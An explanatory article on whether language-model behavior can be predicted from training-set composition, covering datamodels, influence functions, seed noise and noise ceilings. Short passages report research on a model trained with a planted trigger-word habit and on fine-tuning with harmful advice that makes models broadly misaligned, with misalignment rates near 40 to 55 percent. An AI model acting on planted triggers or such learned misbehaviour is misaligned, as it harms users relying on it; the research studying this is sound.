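# How Well Model Behavior Can Be Predicted from Training-Set Composition

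## What does it mean to predict a model's behavior from its training data?

A language model learns from text that its developers collect. Training-set composition is what that text contains and in what proportions. Composition clearly matters, since a model that never sees French will not write it. It is less clear whether anyone can predict, with numbers, what a given change in composition will do. Some researchers vary which individual examples go into the training set. Others vary the mixture, which is the share that comes from each source, such as web text, code or books. A newer group changes what the text says about some subject and then measures the model's values. Researchers also differ in what they try to predict. It may be the loss (a number for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen), a benchmark score, or a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way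 across many situations, such as flattering users or refusing harmful requests.

### From raw text to an assistant

At each step of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to make the actual next token a little more probable. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data anyone can download. Their pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

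The team next midtrained the models on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve math, code and question answering, then trained them on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to get them used to long documents. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, point out that "midtraining" has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialized data with general text, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training.

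Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. Both stages use far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows Olmo 3's post-training recipe, uses 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs.

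Many developers end training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes attempts at a task and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. The idea of predicting behavior from a training set does not fit this stage well, because much of the text the model learns from does not exist until the run is under way. Developers can describe little more than the tasks and the reward in advance.

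Every training run also involves random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with the same data and code throughout. Such comparisons are the only direct way to find out how much two models can differ when their training data has the same composition.

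### Describing what is in a training set

The most exact way to describe a training set is example by example. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) represents a data set as a list of weights, one for each example in a pool, where zero leaves the example out and a positive number includes it. For Olmo 3's pretraining data, that list would have 3.87 billion entries, one per document. The list omits almost nothing except the order of the examples, but it covers only documents in the pool, so it doesn't help with new ones.

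Source shares are much coarser. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture was 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.9% code and 2.6% math-heavy web pages, with small amounts of arXiv papers and Wikipedia. Researchers can easily vary these few numbers in an experiment, but two data sets with identical shares can contain very different web pages.

Composition can also mean properties of the content, whatever its source. Ettinger and colleagues used automatic classifiers to sort their web text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, which gives 480 bins. *Alignment Pretraining* examines how training text portrays AI systems, a property closer to values. Properties seem like a natural basis for predicting a model's dispositions, since "contains many stories of AI betraying people" sounds more relevant to its character than "is 76% web pages". But someone has to guess which property is relevant before measuring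 it, and any classifier errors carry over into the description.

### What the claim could mean

After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, James Betker wrote in the blog post *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that image generators with quite different designs produced the same images when trained on the same data. Betker concluded that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else," and not by its architecture, optimizer or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Betker offered no measurements, and limited the claim to models with enough weights and enough training time.

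People can mean at least three things by a sentence like that, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The weakest reading is that data, code and seed together fix the result. This is true almost by definition, since a computer program with the same inputs gives the same output, but rounding can cause exceptions. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digit, and a graphics processor splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes in an order that depends on the hardware. Even differences this small can matter. In an experiment from *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing a single bit of one starting weight led to a substantially different trained network.

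Engineers can remove this problem if they accept slower training. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism, where one machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different kinds of hardware agree bit for bit. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model to the stricter standard of reproducibility, so that outsiders can replay and check any step of its pretraining. Determinism is also used in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system with deterministic low-level routines, included partly to make debugging easier. Even with these methods, the code and random seed determine the outcome as much as the data does, and the only way to learn the outcome is to run the training.

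A more substantial reading is that data matter more than architecture and the other choices. Betker's observation about image generators is relevant to this claim, but testing the comparison requires runs in which both data and architecture vary. Models also converge less reliably than Betker's post suggests. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token probabilities differed between models with different seeds over the course of training. The models converged early, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. This fits Betker's condition about having enough weights, and it also means that below some size the data set does not fully determine the model, even when the architecture stays the same.

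A third meaning is forecasting, which is saying before training how a model will behave, given the composition of its training data. A developer would need this to screen a data set before spending months of computing time on it. Forecasting does not follow from the other two meanings. The data could determine everything about a model even if training it were the only way to find out how it behaves, just as a program's source code fixes its output but running the program may be the only way to see that output. Conversely, forecasts could work very well in a laboratory that always uses one architecture, even if architecture also has a large effect on behavior.

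### Attribution after training, prediction before it

Much of the quantitative work starts from a finished model. *TRAK* (2023) defines data attribution as tracing a model's predictions back to the training examples that informed them. Forecasting starts instead from a data set that nobody has trained on yet. Counterfactual retraining, which means changing the data, training again and observing the result, can test both. Ilyas and Engstrom combine the two as "predictive data attribution", where the goal is a quickly computed function that approximates what a model would do after training on any given weighting of a pool of training data. Datamodels, which are simple functions fitted on many training runs, are one example. Functions of this kind usually predict only the effect of removing or reweighting examples from a known pool, which is much easier than forecasting the effect of new material.

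Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that a document's past contribution and its value in a future run are separate quantities. Text that helped build an ability may add little once the model has it, and text that did nothing early on may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. They also note that deleting a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing the whole mixture are different interventions, so an estimate of one's effect does not apply to the others.

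Coalson and colleagues (2025) scored training documents by their estimated influence on toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33%, but also made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. Keeping the documents, scoring individual tokens and penalizing dense clusters of the highest-scoring ones during pretraining worked far better, cutting toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The scores therefore contained information about where toxicity came from, but deleting the most influential documents was a poor way to reduce it.

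### How much of the variation do the data explain?

Researchers usually score predictions by correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely predicted and observed values rise and fall together. Many use rank correlation, which measures only how well the predictions order the outcomes. For a straight-line prediction, the square of the ordinary correlation is the share of the outcomes' variance (their average squared distance from their mean) that the prediction explains. With a correlation of 0.5, the prediction explains a quarter of the variance.

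Suppose a developer trains on data set A with two seeds and gets models that misbehave 10% and 14% of the time. Data set B, also with two seeds, gives 30% and 34%. The overall mean is 22%, and the squared distances from it are 144, 64, 64 and 144, which sum to 416. If each result is replaced with the average for its data set, 12% for A and 32% for B, every result is 10 points from the overall mean and the squared distances sum to 400. The choice of data set therefore explains 400/416 of the variance, or about 96%, and the remaining 4% comes from the seeds.

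Now suppose B gives 12% and 16% instead. The spread across seeds is the same as before, but the averages are 12 and 14, the total is 20, and the part due to data is 4, so data explain 20%. Even that may be too high, because with only two seeds per data set, seeds alone would routinely produce a 2-point gap between averages. The learning algorithm is the same in both cases, but B is much more like A in the second. The share of a model's behavior that comes from its data therefore depends on which data sets are compared, and any percentage needs to be reported with the range of data sets behind it.

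The example also has a noise ceiling, the best score that any predictor could reach given the randomness in training and measurement. Someone who knew the average effect of each data set perfectly would predict 12 and 32 in the first case and still miss every run by 2 points. The ceiling there is 96% of the variance, or a correlation of 0.98. In the second case, if the 20% figure is accurate, the ceiling is a correlation of 0.45. Over many data sets as similar to each other as those in the second case, a forecaster with a correlation of 0.40 would look mediocre but would explain 16% of the variance out of a possible 20%, or 80% of what any forecaster could explain.

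Ilyas and Engstrom write the same point as a formula. If $f(w)$ is the model's output after training on data set $w$, and $\hat f(w)$ is the prediction, the expected squared error over training randomness is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big].$$

A better method can shrink the first term on the right. The second term comes from randomness in the training process, so no knowledge of the data can reduce it. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the seed and asking how one specific model would have turned out with different data. Scores from this fixed-seed setting are not comparable with scores over fresh seeds, where the best achievable score is lower.

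Researchers have to estimate the ceiling from repeated runs. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, did this for 18 post-training runs on two small base models, asking which math problems each run improved. The method splits the runs into halves, averages the gains within each half, and correlates the two sets of averages. If that correlation is $r$, the reliability of the average over all runs is $R = 2r/(1+r)$, and the ceiling is $\sqrt{R}$. On one base model the ceiling was 0.95, and the best signal available before training correlated with the gains at 0.52. That signal captured $0.52^2/0.95^2$, or 30%, of the explainable variance, compared with 24% on the other base model.

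Duan's signals were based on how models already performed on the problems, not on the composition of the training data. The runs used different training data, but the effects of those differences on individual runs count as noise in the calculation. The same signals captured 54% and 58% of the explainable variance in final accuracy, about twice the figure for gains, because final accuracy depends so much on the base model. A forecast of how often a model will misbehave could look impressive for the same reason, while predicting very little of what the new data will change.

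The ceiling on predictability also depends on what one measures. Loss varies little between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts its standard deviation at about 0.008 for a model of 300 million parameters, and the figure is similar whether one varies the starting weights, the data order or both. Benchmark results vary more. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), accuracy varied greatly between seeds for models of 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order fixed.

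Sometimes the effect of data is large enough that variation between seeds matters little. Olmo 3's largest model scored 48.4 on a group of math tests after pretraining. Two midtraining runs with different seeds raised the score to 66.8 and 65.4. The two runs differed by only 1.4 points, while midtraining added about 18, though that stage added training as well as changing the data. Few developers can afford even this check at scale. *Signal and Noise (2025)* treats repeated training with new seeds as too expensive for large models and instead uses the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run.

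For trained-in behaviors, the spread can be much wider. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a 1.5-billion-parameter model's planted habit of answering a nonsense word with a particular made-up token. Three runs with identical settings but different seeds showed the habit on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. Measurement error with 20 prompts is roughly 10 points, far too small to explain these differences. Someone who knew the recipe perfectly could have done no better than to predict the average, 70%, which was 30 points off for two of the three runs.

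## Can a model's output be predicted from which examples it was trained on?

Small image classifiers train in seconds, so researchers can train hundreds of thousands of them on different data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) did this to study how a classifier's output on a single test image depends on which images it was trained on. For each test image, they fitted a simple function, which they called a datamodel, that predicts the output from a list of the training images used.

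### Fitting a datamodel

The researchers drew a random subset from a fixed pool of training images, trained a classifier on it from scratch and recorded how it did on a test image, such as a picture of a cat. They repeated this with many thousands of other random subsets.

They recorded the correct-class margin, which is the score a classifier gives the right class minus the highest score it gives any wrong class. A positive margin means the classifier got the image right. Recording only right or wrong would have given too little information, because every model got the same result on over 30% of the test images.

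The last step is a regression. Write $f(S')$ for the margin on the cat after training on subset $S'$. The datamodel is

$$g_\theta(S')=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S'}\theta_i,$$

so each training example $i$ in the subset adds a fixed amount $\theta_i$, whatever else the subset contains. The fitted weights are the ones that minimize

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(g_\theta(S_j)-f(S_j)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|$$

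over the $m$ subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$. The first term is ordinary squared error. The second is a penalty that sets a weight to zero unless the example clearly improves the predictions, on the assumption that most training images don't matter for any one test image. The penalty turns out to be very important. Without it, 300,000 training runs gave worse predictions on new subsets than 10,000 runs with a well-chosen penalty.

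As a toy example that ignores the penalty and any randomness in training, suppose the pool has three images: two cats, A and B, and a dog, C, that looks a bit like the cat in the test image. The margin is 2.5 after training on A and B, 0 after A and C, −1 after B and C, and 1 after all three. Dropping C from the full pool raises the margin from 1 to 2.5, so $\theta_C=-1.5$. In the same way, $\theta_B=1$ and $\theta_A=2$, which leaves $\theta_0=-0.5$. The datamodel then predicts a margin of $-0.5+2=1.5$ for training on A alone, which was not one of the four runs. If a real run gives 0.7 instead, either training was noisy or the examples interact, for example because A helps less without B.

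The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the training images. At 17 seconds per classifier, this takes about a week on a machine with eight graphics processors. They used the same classifiers for every test image. They also trained 150,000 classifiers on halves of a satellite-image collection with 62 types of land use. These were much less accurate, at 26% compared with 90% for CIFAR-10.

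### What the 0.99 correlation measures

On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the expected margins. This is striking because the method uses no pixels and only adds up a weight for each training image in the subset. Ilyas and colleagues say they have very little justification for why a linear function should work so well.

However, the expected margins were averages. For each new subset, the researchers trained 100 models and took the mean of their margins, which cancels most of the randomness between runs. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of the expected margins (the signal) and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance that randomness adds to a single run. Someone who knew every expected margin exactly would correlate with averages of $T$ runs at

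$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2/T}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, this gives $\sqrt{1/1.01}\approx 0.995$ for averages of 100 runs and $\sqrt{1/2}\approx 0.71$ for single runs, even though the predictor is perfect in both cases.

The formula can also be used to estimate the correlation with single runs from the correlation with averages. If the noise variance were more than about twice the signal variance, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 0.99 with averages of 100 runs. A predictor whose correlation with those averages is exactly 0.99 could therefore have a correlation with single runs anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.99. Averages are the right target for someone who wants to know how training data affect a model on average, but a developer who will train only one model needs the single-run figure.

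The 0.99 correlation also pools different test images. Some images are easy for nearly every classifier and others are hard, so a predictor that ignored the subset and returned each image's usual margin would already do well. If differences between images made up 90% of the variance in expected margins, and differences between subsets only 10%, this predictor would score $\sqrt{0.9}\approx 0.95$. With the same hypothetical figures, a datamodel that scored 0.99 would leave 2% of the total variance unexplained, so it would still account for about four-fifths of the variance due to subsets. Ilyas and colleagues also looked at individual images, and three randomly chosen ones show the same straight-line relationship. The datamodels are therefore clearly picking up real effects of the training data, but the pooled correlation overstates how much those effects contribute to the accuracy of the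 predictions.

A stricter comparison in the paper uses single runs. The researchers estimated how much squared error comes from training randomness alone and plotted this optimal error as a flat line. On the same chart, they plotted the datamodels' total error against the number of training runs used to fit them. The gap between the total error and the line is error that a better datamodel could remove. Converting that gap into a share of variance explained would also require knowing how much each image's margin varies from subset to subset.

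### Removing chosen examples

New random halves of the training set resemble the ones used for fitting, so predicting results on them is a fairly easy test. Ilyas and colleagues also removed selected examples from the full training set. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they removed between 10 and 1,280 training images. They selected those with the largest positive weights in the datamodel, those with the most negative weights, or those that other methods scored as most similar or influential. The predicted change in margin, which is the sum of the removed images' weights, correlated with the actual change at 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for satellite images.

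These correlations mostly avoid the pooling problem. The researchers measured each change from the same test image's margin under the full training set, so an image's general difficulty no longer helps the prediction. The actual changes are still averages, this time over 20 retrained models. If the noise in a single model had the same variance as the signal, a perfect predictor would correlate with these averages at 0.98.

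The same method can show how few training examples a prediction depends on. Ilyas and colleagues define the data support of a test image as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes classifiers misclassify it on average. Because they could not try every set, they removed the images with the largest weights, retrained, and looked for the point where the average margin fell below zero. Removing some 200 to 250 chosen training images (0.4% to 0.5% of the training set) was enough for about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. With the best alternative method, more than 600 images had to be removed before the same fifth were misclassified.

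These are upper limits, because the search may have missed a smaller set. They also include a 20% safety margin, because removing the number of training images first estimated flipped the predictions for only 67% of the test images, compared with 92% with the margin. Changing labels has a stronger effect than removing images. Giving 35 chosen training images the same wrong label was enough to flip the predictions for half of the test images.

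Some of this brittleness probably comes from near-copies. For roughly 10% of the test images, most annotators agreed that a training image showed the same scene, and a classifier may need that one training image to get an odd test image right. Whatever the cause, coarse descriptions of the data would miss it. Even if all 250 removed images were cats, the share of cats in the training set would fall only from 10% to about 9.5%. (Each removal targets a single test image, so this does not mean that 250 images can wreck the classifier as a whole.)

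### How far the predictions reach

A datamodel's weights depend on the size of the subsets used to fit it, and no single set of additive weights is right for every kind of removal. For example, suppose ten interchangeable training images together add 3 points of margin as long as at least one of them is present. In random halves of the training set, all ten are missing only about once in a thousand runs, so the regression estimates almost no effect. Without the penalty, the ten weights add up to 0.06, although removing all ten images would lower the margin by 3 points. The weights add up to about 4 when each subset contains a fifth of the training set, and to almost 12 when it contains a tenth.

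Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation, where small subsets were better for detecting the effects of large groups of examples and large subsets were better for detecting the effects of small groups. They therefore fitted datamodels using several subset sizes. For the one-tenth size, they trained 1.5 million CIFAR-10 classifiers, each on a tenth of the training set.

Random subsets also vary little in their overall makeup. Cats are 10% of the CIFAR-10 pool, and in a random half their share almost always lies between 9.7% and 10.3%. The fitting data therefore contain almost no information about what happens when the share of cats doubles. When the team tested the method by removing up to 20% of the training set, the overall correlation stayed high, but the predictions became less exact. Predictions also carried over, though less well, to a different classifier architecture.

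A harder limit is that datamodels, like other attribution methods, only cover a fixed pool of training examples. A datamodel has one weight for each image in the pool and doesn't use the images' content, so it can't score an image outside the pool.

### Choosing text for language models

Pretraining a language model 300,000 times is infeasible, so Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, estimated the datamodel's weights from the gradients of four small models with 125 million parameters each, while keeping its additive form. They predicted how much each of about 217 million pieces of text from a web scrape would raise or lower the loss on three target tasks (reading comprehension, trivia questions and completing passages), then trained on the pieces predicted to lower it most.

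A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the selected text performed as well, on average across 15 benchmarks, as one trained on random text with twice the compute. Two common filters, which pick text resembling sources such as Wikipedia and books, did no better than random selection. The useful text was often not what a person would pick. For example, the text selected for a reading comprehension task built on Wikipedia articles included an advertisement for leather sofas that contained a question.

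The gains were uneven, with accuracy rising from 7.5% to 15.6% on questions about news articles but falling from 44.9% to 42.3% on a test of everyday sentence completion. Selecting useful training data also requires less than accurate prediction does, because the top-ranked pieces only have to be better than average, even if the predicted losses are far from the real ones.

More recent work tries to return to using subsets without retraining the model on each one. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) trains small add-ons that shift a fixed language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to imitate the effect of training on a given subset. It then solves for the weights of individual examples, as in a datamodel. Its largest setting had 1,000 subsets and 11.4 million examples, so there were far more unknown weights than measurements. The problem is solvable only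 if very few examples matter for each output. If 50 do, the theory requires on the order of $50\ln(11.4\text{ million}/50)\approx 617$ subsets.

Dagli and colleagues report that their method agrees with retraining better than earlier methods do on pretraining data, using less than a twelfth of the compute. But their add-ons are trained partly to make the effects of subsets add up, so the additivity of the simulated effects is not evidence that real training is additive. Only comparisons with retrained models can test that.

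### Do example effects carry over to larger models?

Using a 125-million-parameter model to choose data for a larger one assumes that the same examples help both. For whole data sets, this often seems to hold. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten training sets. Across these sets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model that used 175 times as much compute. This held even on some tasks where the small model's answers were no better than guessing. When the compute gap was 370 times, the agreement weakened on two of the six test sets. Agreement also varied a lot between individual test items, and was much better on some benchmarks than on others.

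Those ten training sets differed far more than random halves of one pool, since they included single sources such as Wikipedia. Khaddaj and colleagues studied the effects of individual examples in image classifiers. They estimated datamodel weights with a fast gradient method and scored them by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random subsets of the training data. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, datamodel weights from the large model itself scored 0.21, and those from models up to 1,000 times smaller scored at least 0.19.

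The small models therefore did only slightly worse than the large ones, but the large models' scores were already low. The paper attributes the low scores to both the estimation method and the randomness of retraining, and better estimates might reveal differences between small and large models that the current ones are too noisy to show. The 0.21 is also not comparable with the 0.99 for CIFAR-10, which pooled test images and used weights fitted on hundreds of thousands of real training runs.

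Training settings can matter as much as model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that slightly increasing the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) changed which of two versions of a web data set looked better in a 125-million-parameter model. To address this, they trained the small model with a very low learning rate. Across 23 data sets, this raised the rank correlation between the small model's results and those of a tuned 1-billion-parameter model above 0.95.

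Their explanation also bears on why additive datamodels might work. After one training step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in loss on held-out text is roughly

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^{\top}H\,\nabla\ell,$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient on the training data, $\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on the held-out text, and $H$ describes how the held-out loss curves. The training gradient is an average over examples, so the first term is a sum of separate contributions, one per example. The second term multiplies examples together. A tiny $\eta$ makes the second term negligible, but real training uses larger steps and many of them, which gives interactions much more room.

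Two papers from September 2026 directly compare how training examples affect different language models. One of them, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples and 49.5% of their bottom 1,600. Two random lists of that length would share about 2.5%, so the overlap is far above chance, but more than half of each list still differed between the models.

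The small model's ranking was useful for larger models too. Rewriting the responses in the listed examples generally changed the larger models' behavior substantially more than rewriting those in random examples. But deleting the listed examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects even in the model that produced the ranking. The shared rankings are therefore not good evidence that the effects of deletion, which a datamodel is supposed to predict, carry over to larger models.

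Deletion did work in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models on harmful advice that makes them misbehave more broadly. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained on bad career advice, the misalignment rate was about 40% after removing the most influential fifth of the examples, compared with almost 55% after removing the least influential fifth. The gap was generally smaller when the influence scores came from other models.

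On bad car advice, the scores from most pairs of models had a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.6. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, which gives a rough ceiling for different models. If the ceiling is 0.8, most pairs reached about 40% to 75% of it on car advice. Paulo and colleagues found no clear tendency for models of the same family to agree more. When one model's scores worked well for a second model, the second's scores did not necessarily work as well for the first. Someone who can only score examples with a small model should therefore expect a usable but worse list for the large one, and should check it by retraining before relying on it for a new data set.

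## Can the effect of training examples be computed without retraining?

Datamodels require a lot of compute because the training has to be run many times. An influence function instead starts from one trained model and uses derivatives to estimate how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces the idea to the robust statistics of the 1970s. Its use in deep learning began with a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang.

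### From one example to a change in output

The calculation uses two kinds of derivative. The gradient of a loss lists, for each of the model's parameters (its weights), how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian describes how the loss curves. It is a square table, with a row and a column for each parameter, that shows how fast each entry in the gradient changes as each parameter changes.

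In the ideal case, training finds the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta).$$

At that point the average gradient is zero. Individual examples still pull the parameters in different directions, but the pulls cancel. Now give one example $z$ a little extra importance $\epsilon$. Its extra pull, $\epsilon\nabla\ell(z)$, upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until the rest of the data pulls back equally hard. For a small shift $\Delta\theta$, the change in the gradient is the Hessian $H$ times the shift, so the new balance is

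$$H\,\Delta\theta+\epsilon\nabla\ell(z)=0,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta\theta=-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z).$$

Removing the example takes away its whole share of the average, so $\epsilon=-1/n$. An output $\phi$, such as the loss on a test question, then changes by roughly

$$\Delta\phi\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z).$$

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides a training example's gradient by the curvature of the loss in each direction. The same gradient therefore moves the parameters much farther where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply.

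For example, a model might have a single parameter $\theta$, always predict $\theta$, and have loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ on a training number $x$. If the ten training numbers have a mean of 5, training ends at $\theta=5$. If one of them is 14, its gradient is $5-14=-9$ and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated shift in $\theta$ from removing it is $-9/10=-0.9$, to 4.1. Retraining gives the mean of the other nine numbers, which is 4. On a test number of 3, the original loss and its gradient are both 2, so the formula predicts that the loss changes by $2\times(-0.9)=-1.8$, to 0.2. The real loss after retraining is 0.5. Both errors come from treating curves as straight lines, and both would be tiny if 14 were one number among thousands.

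### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point, that it curves upward from that point in every direction, and that training reaches it. Neural networks usually violate all three assumptions. A network with more parameters than training examples has many equally good solutions. The Hessian is zero along the flat directions between them, so it has no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, when it can still curve downward in some directions.

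The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is related but never has downward curvature, and then damp it by adding a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Damping makes the calculation possible but changes the result. In the one-parameter example, $\lambda=1$ raises the curvature from 1 to 2 and halves the estimated shift to −0.45.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested influence estimates against retraining. For each model, they chose 20 random training examples, retrained without each one in turn, and compared the change in test loss with the influence estimate. The estimates matched retraining well for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum. For five neural networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlations between the estimates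 and the actual changes were between −0.08 and 0.12. Twenty deletions are too few to tell a weak relationship from none, but a strong one would have shown up.

"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" splits the mismatch between influence-function estimates and actual retraining into five parts, three of which caused most of it. First, retraining starts from the original parameters, while the influence-function formula describes a small move away from the finished model. Second, damping keeps that move artificially short. Third, if the original run stopped early, the retrained model also differs because training continues to fit all the other examples, a change that has little to do with the deleted example. The other two parts, treating curves as straight lines and inverting the matrix only approximately, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

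Influence functions are instead good estimates of what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It is computed by raising the finished model's loss on one example while penalizing changes to its predictions on the training data and large changes to its parameters. Across the same five networks, influence estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with this quantity, which is good enough for finding mislabeled examples. But the quantity describes a finished model adjusted to fit an example less well, and a forecaster needs to know how a model trained without that example would behave.

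Influence scores also vary with training noise. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the data by swapping two images. One of those images got a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came later. They also show why averaging over runs doesn't fully settle which examples matter. If removing one example raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, and removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, the average effects are equal. But a developer who trains once would rather remove the first, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would rather remove the second. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues address the same problem by studying how training examples affect the whole distribution of models that a data set can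 produce.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) showed that influence functions lose predictive power as training goes on, even when the seed is fixed and training is deterministic, because the parameters of the original and altered runs drift apart. They also found that a few additional training steps on influential examples could correct a model's mistakes, which fits the view that influence functions describe the finished model better than they describe a retrained one.

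### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, which is too many to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied an approximation called EK-FAC to large language models. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, each example's gradient is the layer's input multiplied by the gradient at the layer's output. If those two vary independently, two small matrices can replace the layer's full matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries and the two small ones have a million each. Another pass over the data then corrects the amount of curvature along each main direction.

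Simplifications like these leave errors that more data cannot remove, as Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. Their alternative, which doesn't use the Hessian, slightly perturbs the trained model's parameters many times and records whether the losses on a training example and a test example rise and fall together. In retraining experiments, this method predicted outcomes about as well as the best classical approximations. It takes less compute than they do when there are only a few test examples, and more when there are many.

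Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced TrackStar and ran it on an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its pretraining data. They computed a gradient for each passage and compressed it to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. They then shrank each gradient's components in the directions where gradients vary most, including directions shared by questions with the same wording. Finally, they scaled each compressed gradient to length one, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages tended to score highest. A passage's score for a question is the dot product of their compressed gradients.

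The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, but the team computed them only once and could reuse them for every question. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) cuts storage by keeping a single bit for each compressed number. Scaling every gradient to the same length discards information about the size of an effect, so TrackStar can rank passages, but its scores do not predict how much an output would change.

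### Differentiating through the whole training run

To test such scores against real retraining, researchers use the LDS. They choose a fraction of the training set to drop, such as 1%, and draw many random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ with that much missing. For each subset they retrain the model and record the true output $f(S_j)$. They also predict it, by taking the original model's output and adding the estimated effects of removing the missing examples. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists,

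$$\text{LDS}=\rho\big([\hat f(S_1),\dots,\hat f(S_m)],\,[f(S_1),\dots,f(S_m)]\big),$$

averaged over the test examples.

Predictions can have a perfect LDS even if they are the wrong size. In the one-parameter model, the predicted shift from removing $k$ of $n$ numbers is always $(n-k)/n$ times the true shift. If half the numbers are removed, each prediction is half the true shift, but the predictions are still in the right order, so the LDS for the parameter is 1.

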